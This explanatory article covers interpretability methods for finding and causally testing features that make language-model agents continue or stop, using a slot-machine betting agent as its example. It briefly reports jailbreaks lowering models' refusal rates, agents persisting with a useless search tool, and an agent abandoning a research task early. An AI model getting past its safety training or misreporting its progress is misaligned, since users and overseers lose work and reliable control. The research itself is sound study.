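# Features inside language models that make them pursue a goal or stop

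## What are features, goals and stopping in a language model?

Language models generate text one piece at a time, and many now work as agents, which are programs that search databases, write code or play games over a long series of steps. At every step, the model's output either continues the activity or ends it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, look for the internal features that influence which happens. Some features only correlate with persisting or quitting, but editing others changes the behaviour, which raises the question of whether the model is pursuing an objective of its own.

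Suppose a user gives an agent 100 dollars and a slot machine and tells it to double the money. Each round, the agent can bet or quit. The machine uses the odds from *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), which tested six language models. A bet wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake, so each dollar bet returns 90 cents on average. A single 50-dollar bet has a 30% chance of bringing the balance to exactly 200 dollars. Every bet lowers the average final balance, so no betting plan can give a 50% chance of doubling the money, which would require an average of at least 100 dollars. An agent that maximises its average final balance therefore quits before the first round, while one that maximises its chance of reaching 200 dollars has to play. A few rounds of betting could come from the goal of reaching 200 dollars or from a habit of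 betting whenever a slot machine appears in the text.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector as a residual stream that every part reads from and adds to:

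$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at one token as it enters layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what that layer's attention and MLP parts add. The stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added, and information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer for one token. It has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

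After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher score means a higher probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If the betting agent's reply must begin with "Bet" or "Stop", then, leaving aside a rescaling step, the gap between the two scores is

$$z_{\text{Stop}} - z_{\text{Bet}} = (w_{\text{Stop}} - w_{\text{Bet}})\cdot x_{\text{final}}$$

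where each $w$ is the row of the matrix that belongs to that token. So the last layer always has a direction that separates quitting from betting, simply because the model has to output one word or the other. Finding it says nothing about why the agent quits. That has to come from earlier layers, from whatever wrote the balance, the losses or the target into the stream and turned them into the final gap.

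### Features as directions

A feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or, perhaps, "the last four bets lost". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to give, and they offer three working ones without settling on any. What they do commit to is a picture of how networks store features. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $d_i$, a fixed vector in activation space, and when several features are present their directions add up:

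$$x = v_1 d_1 + v_2 d_2 + v_3 d_3 + \dots$$

The number $v_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the current text. After a run of losses, the agent's activation might have a large component along a "losing streak" direction and a very small one along a "close to the target" direction. One reason to expect features to be represented as directions is that transformers compute mostly by multiplying and summing, so a later layer can detect a direction with a single weighted sum.

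The evidence that features are directions is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues looked for the board inside a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that classified each stone as black or white were only 62–75% accurate, but the same kind of probe reached 99% when the labels were "my stone" and "your stone". The information did have a direction, but the researchers had first tested for the wrong feature. Other features have no single direction. For example, some models place the days of the week around a circle. The strong claim that every feature is a direction is therefore false, and the weak claim that some features are directions is close to unfalsifiable. The survey recommends tying each claim to a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset. By that standard, "Language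 models have a quitting direction" is too general. A claim that someone could check is "In this model, at layer 22, over these slot-machine games, this vector separates rounds that end in quitting from rounds that end in a bet".

### Why single neurons will not do, and what a sparse autoencoder does instead

Most single neurons, the individual numbers inside a layer, are poor candidates for features because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that is active during losing streaks might be just as active on legal citations, and switching it off would disturb both. There is even less reason to treat single entries in the residual stream as features, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but completely different individual numbers.

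Elhage and colleagues (2022) trace polysemanticity to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but when each was rare, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, because activity in one feature looks like faint activity in the features it overlaps with. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the network gains more from storing extra features than it loses to interference.

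If that is right, the features are there but no single neuron holds them, and someone has to recover their directions from the mixture. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train for this purpose on a large stock of recorded activations. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), its two steps are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

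$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder, which turns an activation $x$ with $n$ entries into a code $f(x)$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction from the learned dictionary, and the decoder adds these directions in the amounts given by the code. The result, $\hat{x}$, is a rebuilt version of the activation. When researchers talk about turning up an SAE feature, they usually mean adding its decoder column to the residual stream.

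Training minimises a sum of two terms, here in the form that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and minimising it makes the code keep the information in the activation. This would teach us little without a second term, because a code with more entries than the activation can copy it perfectly by spreading the information across all its entries. The second term adds up the sizes of the code's entries, and minimising it pushes them towards zero. If it were the only term, every entry would be zero. Together, the two terms favour a code that describes each activation with a few entries from a large dictionary. After the fourth loss, these might perhaps be one entry for losing streaks,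 one for sums of money and one for menus of options. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms, and Cunningham and colleagues found that a higher weight on sparsity makes the reconstruction less accurate. They also had to fix the length of the dictionary directions, since the network could otherwise reduce the second term by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions, without making the code sparser.

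This training uses no labels for gambling, stopping or any other meaning. People, or other language models, add them afterwards by looking at the text on which a feature is active, and the labels vary in quality. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, the description "words beginning with 'w'" predicted a feature's activity fairly well, with a score of 0.55. The description of a neighbouring feature, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which is worse than a description with no predictive value.

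### Forms of stopping

Stopping can refer to at least five different acts in a language model's output, and a single reply can include some of them without the others.

| What ends | The output that ends it | In the betting example |
|---|---|---|
| The message | An end-of-sequence token | The text breaks off after "Bet 50 dollars" |
| The reasoning phase | A marker that closes the working-out | The model leaves the odds and states a choice |
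| The activity | A "stop" option or a final-answer action | "Stop playing" |
| The task, unfinished | A message that returns control to the user | At 120 dollars, the agent reports and waits |
| The conversation | A call to an exit tool, or an agreed phrase | The agent closes the chat |

An agent that writes "Bet 50 dollars" and then an end-of-sequence token has ended its message but continued the game. An edit that made that token more likely would shorten the agent's messages but might not change its gambling. Bankruptcy or a limit on the number of steps can also end the game, but neither counts as stopping behaviour because neither comes from the model.

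In a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, reaching an answer and ending the reasoning are separate events. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five such models produced 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching the answer they finally gave. A model can also stop long before its task is finished. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had a multi-stage research task to complete on its own. It sketched a hypothesis, announced "Ready for your next instruction" and ended its turn after about 65 seconds, without writing any experiment code.

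Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, let models leave a conversation by calling a tool, outputting a fixed phrase, or answering a direct question about whether to leave. When continuing real conversations, models left 0.28% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. Correcting for false positives and for the use of other models' transcripts lowers this range to between 0.06% and 7%. Leaving differs from refusing. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training, lowered the refusal rate of two Qwen models but tended to raise their rate of leaving. A feature that controls one of these outputs may well influence another, but a separate experiment would have to test that.

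### Three meanings of "goal"

"Goal" is just as ambiguous. In the betting example, it can refer to the user's sentence, "double the money". *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word in this sense when it defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities "to achieve a given goal". The experimenter knows the goal, having written it, and only has to measure how far the model's efforts go towards it.

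A goal can also be a disposition left by training, whether or not anyone intended it. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. They then measured an internal direction that tracks whether the model's current approach seems to be succeeding. Before training, the favoured word scored highest on that direction in 21% of trials, which is about chance. After training, it did so in 36%, although no prompt had made the word a goal. Training could likewise leave a betting agent with a tendency to keep playing that has nothing to do with the user's 200 dollars.

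In the most demanding sense, a goal is an outcome that the model represents internally and uses to compare and choose actions. An agent with this kind of goal would represent something like "a balance of 200" in its activations and rate bets by how likely they are to lead there. Changing that representation to 150 without changing the prompt should then make the agent quit at 150, which would not happen if it were betting only out of habit. The formal criteria for such an internal optimisation target are stricter than this.

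*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives partial evidence that a language model agent can have a goal. Its agent, which ran on GPT-OSS-20B, had to walk across a grid to a goal square. Probes, simple models fitted to predict a label from activations, recovered the rough position of that square and some of the agent's next moves. The model therefore represents the outcome, but probes cannot show whether the agent uses that representation to choose its moves. The agent's behaviour alone would sometimes have been misleading. When the grid contained a key but no door for it to open, the agent still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. An observer might conclude that the agent had a goal of gathering keys, though a learned pull towards keys explains the same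 moves more simply.

### Accompanying and causing

Models can represent something without acting on it, and this gap is widest for stopping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. They asked the agents to judge each result in a separate copy of the conversation. The agents called the results useless 97–100% of the time but mostly kept searching. After five such verdicts in a row, Qwen3-8B gave an answer on only 1 of 292 questions. A probe could therefore detect very accurately that an agent knows its tool has failed, without showing an engineer how to make the agent stop.

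A feature can also predict quitting without influencing the model's choice. In the slot-machine game, quitting is correlated with a low balance, a late round and a string of losses, so any direction that tracks one of these will predict quitting to some extent. To show that a feature causes quitting, researchers have to change it and check whether quitting changes.

The clearest demonstration so far comes from networks much simpler than a language model. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to copy a sequence two, three or four times and then emit an end-of-sequence token. The networks' internal state encoded how much copying remained. At the boundary between two copies, Dräger shifted that state to where it would normally be with one fewer copy left. In 94.4% of new sequences, the network then stopped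 one copy early and made no errors before that point. The edited feature, a count of the work remaining, is present long before the score of the end-of-sequence token starts to rise.

The features that detect a concept in a language model often differ from those that affect what the model does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates SAE features that match the input text from those that shape the output. Only the second kind is much use for changing what a model writes, even when the first kind looks more relevant to the topic. Lee, Shin and colleagues found the same split in a model playing a slot machine. Pushing its activations along the direction that best detected risky betting did not change the wager, but pushing them along a direction built from the model's own bold and cautious bets did.

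## How are features linked to continuing or stopping found?

Researchers start with a table that has one row per decision. Each row holds the model's activations just before it chose, a label for its choice, and facts about the situation, such as the balance and the round number. Researchers look for features or directions whose values differ between the "continue" and "stop" rows, then check whether the difference holds in episodes they kept out of the search. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) recommends fixing the hypotheses and success criteria before collecting any data, and treating every feature found as a candidate until an intervention confirms it.

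### Building the table

The label limits which features a search can find. The first version of Lee and colleagues' slot-machine study compared the last decision in games that ended in bankruptcy with the last decision in games that the model chose to leave. That label describes how a whole game ended, and a model can leave after cautious play or after a lucky run. The revised version adds labels for single rounds, such as the share of the balance that the model stakes and whether it raises its bet after a loss. These are more precise, but the slot-machine regressions that use them leave out the rounds in which the model quit, so they capture how boldly the model continues rather than whether it continues.

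*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) labelled each step of an agent's work by whether the dataset's reference solution called a tool there. A probe trained on these labels learns when a tool is needed, whether or not the model is about to use one.

Researchers can wait for a model to continue in some cases and stop in others, or write prompts to produce both outcomes. Waiting yields real decisions, but the groups are often unequal in size. Lee and colleagues' first comparison had 211 bankruptcies and 6,189 voluntary stops. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) generated 1,520 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair meant to bring out a trait such as persistence and the other meant to suppress it. Pairing makes the groups equal in size, but any systematic difference in wording between the two kinds of prompt will also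 separate them.

The activations must come from before the decision, because if the recording includes the word "Stop", a probe can succeed by detecting that word. Tatsat and Shater cut the text off at the decision and averaged over the last 32 tokens. Yap used only the last token, so that prompt length would not distort the comparison.

### Ranking SAE features by effect size

The simplest recipe takes SAE features one at a time. It divides the gap between the two group means by the typical spread within the groups, which gives Cohen's $d$:

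$$d = \frac{\bar f_{\text{cont}} - \bar f_{\text{stop}}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{cont}}-1)\,s_{\text{cont}}^2 + (n_{\text{stop}}-1)\,s_{\text{stop}}^2}{n_{\text{cont}}+n_{\text{stop}}-2}}$$

Suppose a feature has values of 2, 3, 3 and 4 in four rounds before the betting agent continues, and 0, 1, 1 and 2 in four rounds before it stops. The means are 3 and 1. In each group the squared deviations add up to 2, so each variance is 2/3, the pooled standard deviation $s$ is about 0.82, and $d$ is about 2.45. By convention, a $d$ of 0.8 counts as a large effect. Dividing by the spread lets us compare a feature whose values run up to 4 with one whose values run up to 400.

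Some researchers instead rank features by AUC, the chance that a feature's reading is higher in a random "continue" round than in a random "stop" round, with ties counting as half. Here the "continue" reading is higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs and tied in one, so the AUC is 0.97. AUC depends only on the order of the readings, so one extreme value cannot dominate it.

The trouble is the number of features. A standard t-test on these eight readings gives a p-value of about 0.013, meaning that a feature unrelated to the decision would show a gap this large 1.3% of the time. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, about 440 would do so by luck. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features to a chosen rate $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

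$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and keeps the first $k$ features. At a rate of 5%, the example feature would get through only if the procedure kept roughly 8,800 features or more. Eight rounds are far too few to pick one feature out of a dictionary.

This correction only accounts for chance differences. The first version of Lee and colleagues' paper required a corrected p-value below 0.001 and an absolute $d$ above 0.3, and 3,365 of 7,594 active features (44%) met both criteria. When so many features separate two groups, the groups probably differ in much more than the decision to continue or stop. These groups also differed in how much money was left, since bankrupt games end with little.

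Ranking also favours features that respond to characteristic words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the 100 features that best separated written-out reasoning from ordinary web text and inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into text without reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of the features became more active. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model then wrote counterexamples, such as non-reasoning text that opened with "Let's break down", and none of the features passed this test. A search for stopping features could go wrong in the same way. The slot-machine prompt adds a line about consecutive losses after a long enough losing streak, and a feature that merely detects this line could rank high.

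Ranking produces a short list of features that a person can inspect one by one, but it misses information that only a combination of features carries.

### Fitting a regression on selected features

A regression weighs many features together. Lee and colleagues pick the 200 SAE features whose readings have the strongest rank correlation with the label, and then fit a ridge regression:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_i \left(y_i - b - w\cdot f_i\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

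Here $f_i$ holds the selected readings in round $i$ and $y_i$ is the label. With 200 weights to adjust, the first term alone could fit accidents of the training rounds. The second term penalises large weights, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily. For a yes-or-no label, Tatsat and Shater use a logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(y=1 \mid f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot f + b)}}$$

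Researchers choose between the ridge penalty, the lasso, and the elastic net, which mixes the two. The lasso penalises the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. If three features all respond to losing streaks, ridge tends to spread the weight among them, while the lasso tends to keep only one. A zero weight is therefore poor evidence that a feature is unrelated to the decision.

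The usual score is $R^2$ on held-out data, the share of the label's variation that the predictions explain. Always guessing the average scores zero, and worse guesses score below zero. After removing the effects of balance and round number, Lee and colleagues' regression predicted the share of the balance bet on the slot machine with an $R^2$ of 0.167 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.109 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The features carry information about the next bet but leave most of the variation unexplained.

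Tatsat and Shater found that a regression on raw activations predicted whether a tool was needed more accurately than their SAE version. They kept the SAE version because an engineer can inspect the features behind a warning.

### Taking a difference of means

This recipe skips the SAE. It averages the activations $h$ in each group and subtracts:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{cont}} - \bar h_{\text{stop}}$$

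Computing $v$ only requires estimating two averages, which leaves little room for overfitting, and $v$ can include information that the SAE's reconstruction loses. Lee and colleagues built their betting direction this way. They first removed the part of each bet that balance and round number could predict. They then subtracted the average activation of the most cautious quarter of rounds from that of the boldest quarter, and scaled the result to length 1. They excluded the 500 games reserved for later tests from the calculation.

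For a single feature and a yes-or-no label, a difference of means carries the same information as a correlation or a regression weight, apart from scale, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, point out. With many entries the recipes diverge, because an unpenalised regression also takes into account how the entries vary together:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\left(\bar h_{\text{cont}} - \bar h_{\text{stop}}\right)$$

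where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose one entry holds a stopping signal plus noise, and another holds only the same noise. The difference of means points along the first entry alone. The regression gives the entries equal and opposite weights, which cancels the noise and predicts better, even though the second entry does not vary with the decision at all. A very heavy ridge penalty pulls the regression back towards the difference of means.

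A difference of means also captures everything else that differs on average between the groups, including money, text length and wording, and it doesn't produce a list of features to inspect.

### Mapping a probe back through the decoder

A probe fitted to SAE features has one weight per feature, so its weights cannot go straight into the residual stream. Yap converts them with the SAE's decoder:

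$$v = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} w = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

where $c_j$ is the dictionary direction of feature $j$. Yap stores these directions as rows, hence the transpose. A feature with weight 0.5 contributes half of its direction, and one with weight −0.25 contributes a quarter of its direction, reversed.

Researchers could instead turn features up inside the SAE, but Yap's SAEs keep only the 64 to 128 largest readings at each token and set the rest to zero, so a small increase in a feature outside that group would have no effect. The mapped vector has no such threshold, so researchers can add it at any strength and still know which features went into it. However, adding it may not change behaviour. Two of Yap's vectors had almost equally accurate probes but very different effects.

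### When money or position explains the gap

Now add the agent's balance to the eight rounds from the worked example:

| Balance (dollars) | Feature reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | Stop |
| 40 | 1 | Stop |
| 40 | 1 | Stop |
| 60 | 2 | Stop |
| 60 | 2 | Continue |
| 80 | 3 | Continue |
| 80 | 3 | Continue |
| 100 | 4 | Continue |

The feature's reading is the balance divided by 20, minus 1. At 60 dollars, the only balance at which the agent made both choices, the reading is 2 whether the agent continues or stops. The $d$ of 2.45 arises because the agent quits when it is short of money and the feature tracks money. A feature that tracks position in the text can give a misleading $d$ in the same way if most stops come late in the game.

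One remedy is to analyse prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length in tokens, as Guo and colleagues do. When they pooled the groups, differences between groups made up most of a typical probe's weight. Lee and colleagues instead train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the label from balance and round number. They then look for features that predict the part of the label the forest missed. In the example, if the forest predicted the label accurately from the balance, there would be nothing left for the feature to predict.

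Lee and colleagues looked for a direction that separates bankruptcy from voluntary stopping across three gambling games, building it on two games and testing it on the third. Controlling for balance by removing it from the activations overturned the result for Gemma, whose direction then did worse than random directions on all three games. LLaMA's direction still did better than random ones, though on one game by only 0.006 in AUC.

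Subtracting the representation of an agent's balance can also remove a cause that the search was meant to find. An agent may quit because it is running out of money, and the representation of its balance is then part of the mechanism. Deleting the balance direction from Gemma's activations did make the model bet more, so results are worth reporting both with and without the correction.

### Testing on held-out episodes

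Researchers usually divide the data into five parts, or folds, fit on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been used for testing. Every step that uses the labels, including the removal of confounds, has to stay inside the training folds. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of breaking this rule when predicting whether LLaMA raised its bet after a loss in a wheel-spinning game. The $R^2$ was 0.779 when they fit the random forest on all the data and 0.293 when they fit it inside the training folds. A forest fit on the test labels leaves information about them in the remainder, which the regression then uses. The leak made no difference when the label was the share of the balance staked, so it is easy to miss by checking only one label.

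All rounds of a game also belong on the same side of the split. Successive prompts repeat most of the recent betting history, so a random split would put near-copies in both training and test data, and a probe could score well by recognising the game. The result can depend on how the data are grouped. On Gemma's slot machine, adding SAE features to a 65-variable record of the game raised $R^2$ by 0.044 when Lee and colleagues grouped folds by game. When they grouped by game state, the gain was 0.0024, below the minimum of 0.017 they had set in advance. Raw activations added 0.059 under both groupings, so the activations contained the information, but the SAE features captured it less reliably.

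Shuffling the labels and rerunning the procedure shows what it would score with nothing to find. If $N$ shuffles produce $r$ scores at least as good as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+r}{1+N}$$

The result also depends on which labels researchers allow to be shuffled. There are 70 ways to assign four "continue" labels to the eight rounds in the table, and only two produce a gap of 2 or more, so the feature appears to do better than chance. But if labels can only move between rounds with the same balance, the only possible swap is between the two 60-dollar rounds. The gap is then always 2, so the feature does no better than chance. Lee and colleagues used this stricter kind of shuffle, within games and within bands of similar balance. For Gemma's bet-raising after losses on the slot machine, the real $R^2$ was 0.246 and the shuffled average was −0.065. None of the 20 shuffles matched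 the real score, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 shuffles.

A feature that passes all these tests is still only a candidate. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, no score computed from recorded activations and outcomes can determine what an edit will do. Ordinary text moves the activations in only some directions, so two networks could behave identically on all of that text but respond differently to an edit that moves the activations in another direction.

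In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search a dictionary of 131,072 features for 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text. They scored each choice partly on "hard negatives", texts that are easily confused with the target, such as English text about Portuguese. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for telling the concept apart, close to the 98.92 for features chosen by experts. For changing what the model wrote, the best agent score was 31.47, against 57.75 for the experts' features. A good hard negative for a stopping feature would be a story about someone leaving a casino, where the model has no decision to make. Starting from a concept also finds only what someone thought to look for, as *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) points out.

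### Describing a feature in words

A search through an SAE identifies features by number, such as 16827 in layer 30, one of the strongest in Lee and colleagues' first ranking. Researchers usually have a language model describe such a feature from the texts on which the feature is most active. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common way to check the description. A model is given only the description and predicts where the feature will be active in other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

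A plausible description of a feature can be wrong. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, described one feature as "third-person singular verbs". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that text written to fit this description did not activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Wrong descriptions also distort tests of new labelling methods when they are used as reference labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reviewed 100 explanations that had scored zero and attributed 43.5% of the failures to poor reference labels and 27% to real errors by the model being tested.

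In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate failures of description from failures of the SAE. A description may miss a shared spelling pattern or context. Or the feature may have no coherent pattern to describe, or two features may divide one concept arbitrarily. A low score does not show which of these happened, and there is no correct answer to check against. Kim and colleagues therefore look for agreement among descriptions by three language models, but they warn that the models may share biases.

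The examples that activate a feature most strongly are not typical of it. To describe a feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's active range, then tests the description on separate articles. *SAGE* (2025) proposes and tests several explanations in turn, because a single attempt can miss some of the patterns a feature responds to.

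The range of readings matters especially for stopping features. The example feature reads between 0 and 4 during the game, but it might reach 40 on resignation letters. A description based on those letters would explain little about what a reading of 3 means at the slot machine. It is more informative to edit the game prompt, by deleting the line about losses, changing the balance or replacing "Stop playing" with "Leave", and see which edit changes the reading.

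## How is a feature shown to cause the behaviour?

Researchers test whether a candidate feature causes a behaviour by editing activations while the network runs. They can push an activation along the feature's direction, delete the part that lies along that direction, or replace the whole activation with one from another run. A model with two numbers inside it shows why such an edit is needed even when a feature predicts the behaviour perfectly.

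### A perfect readout that controls nothing

Suppose a model's activation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and the model stakes this share of its balance:

$$\text{stake} = 0.10 + 0.05\,b$$

In every recorded round, $a$ equals $b$. Fitting a probe to $a$ gives the rule $0.10 + 0.05a$, which predicts every stake perfectly. When both coordinates are 2, the stake is 0.20. Adding 2 to $a$ leaves the stake at 0.20 because the model does not use $a$, whereas the probe's rule predicts 0.30. Adding 2 to $b$ instead raises the stake to 0.30.

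More recordings would not help, because $a$ would equal $b$ in those too, and a model that uses only $a$, one that uses only $b$ and one that uses half of each would still fit equally well. Guo and colleagues' proof relies on this ambiguity. A difference of means gives both coordinates the same weight, so an edit of length 2 along it adds about 1.41 to each. The stake rises by 0.07, even though half of the edit has no effect.

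Guo and colleagues show the problem in a real model, Gemma-2-9B, using the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the SAE feature that their discovery method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, with an edit a quarter of the size.

### Ways of editing an activation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

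$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha u$$

Here $u$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ sets how much of $u$ is added to $h$. If $h = (5, 10)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the component of $h$ along $u$ is $h\cdot u = 11$. Steering with $\alpha = 5$ gives $(8, 14)$, whose component along $u$ is 16. Steering tests whether adding the direction, or subtracting it when $\alpha$ is negative, changes what the model does.

A raw $\alpha$ of 5 is hard to interpret because activations differ in size between layers and models. Lee and colleagues define one unit of dose as 3% of the median length of the activations at that layer, so their strongest dose, 3, adds a vector 9% as long as the median activation. The dose can also be compared with how much the activation normally varies. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared prompts whose worked examples were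 correct with prompts whose examples were scrambled. The vectors that steered the models successfully were 77 times as long as the median change in activation between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors scaled down to the size of that change had little effect.

Projection removal deletes whatever lies along the direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

In the example, removing the component along $u$ subtracts $11u = (6.6, 8.8)$ and leaves $(-1.6, 1.2)$. This tests whether the model's behaviour depended on that component. Later layers can write the component back, so researchers often repeat the removal at every layer. Zero is also not necessarily a neutral value. If the component lies between 8 and 12 in ordinary rounds, setting it to zero produces a state that never normally occurs, and setting it to the average of 10 disrupts the model less.

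Researchers can also set a single SAE feature to a chosen value $c$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \bigl(c - f_j(h)\bigr)\,d_j$$

where $f_j(h)$ is the feature's current reading and $d_j$ is its dictionary direction. They could instead edit the code and decode it, but that would replace the whole activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and behaviour might change because of what the SAE had lost. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), on image models, and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), on models that control robots, both avoid this by adding only the change due to the selected features. Both multiply a feature's reading by a factor, which cannot switch on a feature that currently reads zero. Setting the reading to a chosen value can.

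Setting a feature to zero differs from projection removal because dictionary directions overlap. If the feature's activation is 3 but other features bring the total component along its direction $d_j$ to 5, setting the feature to zero subtracts 3, while projection removal subtracts 5.

Activation patching needs no direction at all. It copies activations from one run, the source, into another, the destination:

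$$h^{\text{dest}}_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h^{\text{source}}_{\ell,t}$$

at a chosen layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with two similar prompts that differ in one key fact. For the betting agent, these could be two prompts with the same balance and the same number of tokens, one in which the last bet lost and one in which it won. The researcher runs the "lost" prompt and saves its activations, then runs the "won" prompt with one activation overwritten, and checks whether the agent now quits. Repeating this for each layer and token shows where the information about the loss affects the decision.

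The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that represent the language. Similarly, patching between the two betting prompts cannot find a component that responds to slot machines in general, because its activation is the same in both.

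The source can also be an average over a group of runs:

$$h \leftarrow \bar h_{\text{group}}$$

Replacing an activation with its average over all rounds removes what is specific to the current round and keeps what the rounds share, so it tests whether the decision depended on those specifics. Using the average over only the rounds that ended in quitting tests whether a typical quitting state is enough to make the agent quit. Shih and colleagues used group averages on a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to track a state through a series of moves. They shifted the activation within a 16-dimensional subspace by the difference between the averages for two states. The model then applied the next move to the substituted state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% when they edited a random subspace of the same size. Replacing the whole activation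 with a group average worked no better, so the 16 dimensions contained everything that mattered at that point.

### Attribution patching

Patching every component separately takes one run per component for each prompt, which is too slow for a dictionary with tens of thousands of features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes:

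$$M(h+\delta) - M(h) \;\approx\; \nabla_h M(h)\cdot\delta$$

$M$ is the output of interest, such as the stake or the probability of quitting, and $\delta$ is the proposed edit. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how to adjust the weights, gives the gradient for every component.

In the toy model the gradient is 0 for $a$ and 0.05 for $b$, so the estimated effects of adding 2 are 0 and 0.10, both exactly right. The gradient avoids the recordings' failure because it is calculated from the model's own computation. When Guo and colleagues switched off single SAE features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91–97% of the cases where it changed, compared with 17–35% for predictions from probes.

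The approximation fails when the output doesn't change in a straight line. Suppose the agent's "Stop" score is 6 higher than its "Bet" score, which gives a 99.8% probability of stopping, and a patch lowers that gap by 8. The probability falls by 88 percentage points, to 12%. But near 99.8%, small changes in the gap barely affect the probability, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 2 points. *AtP* (2024) describes the same failure inside attention, where a component that matters can look irrelevant because an attention weight is close to its maximum. In the betting example, measuring the gap between the scores instead of the probability would solve the problem.

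Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, detect such cases by calculating the next term of the approximation,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

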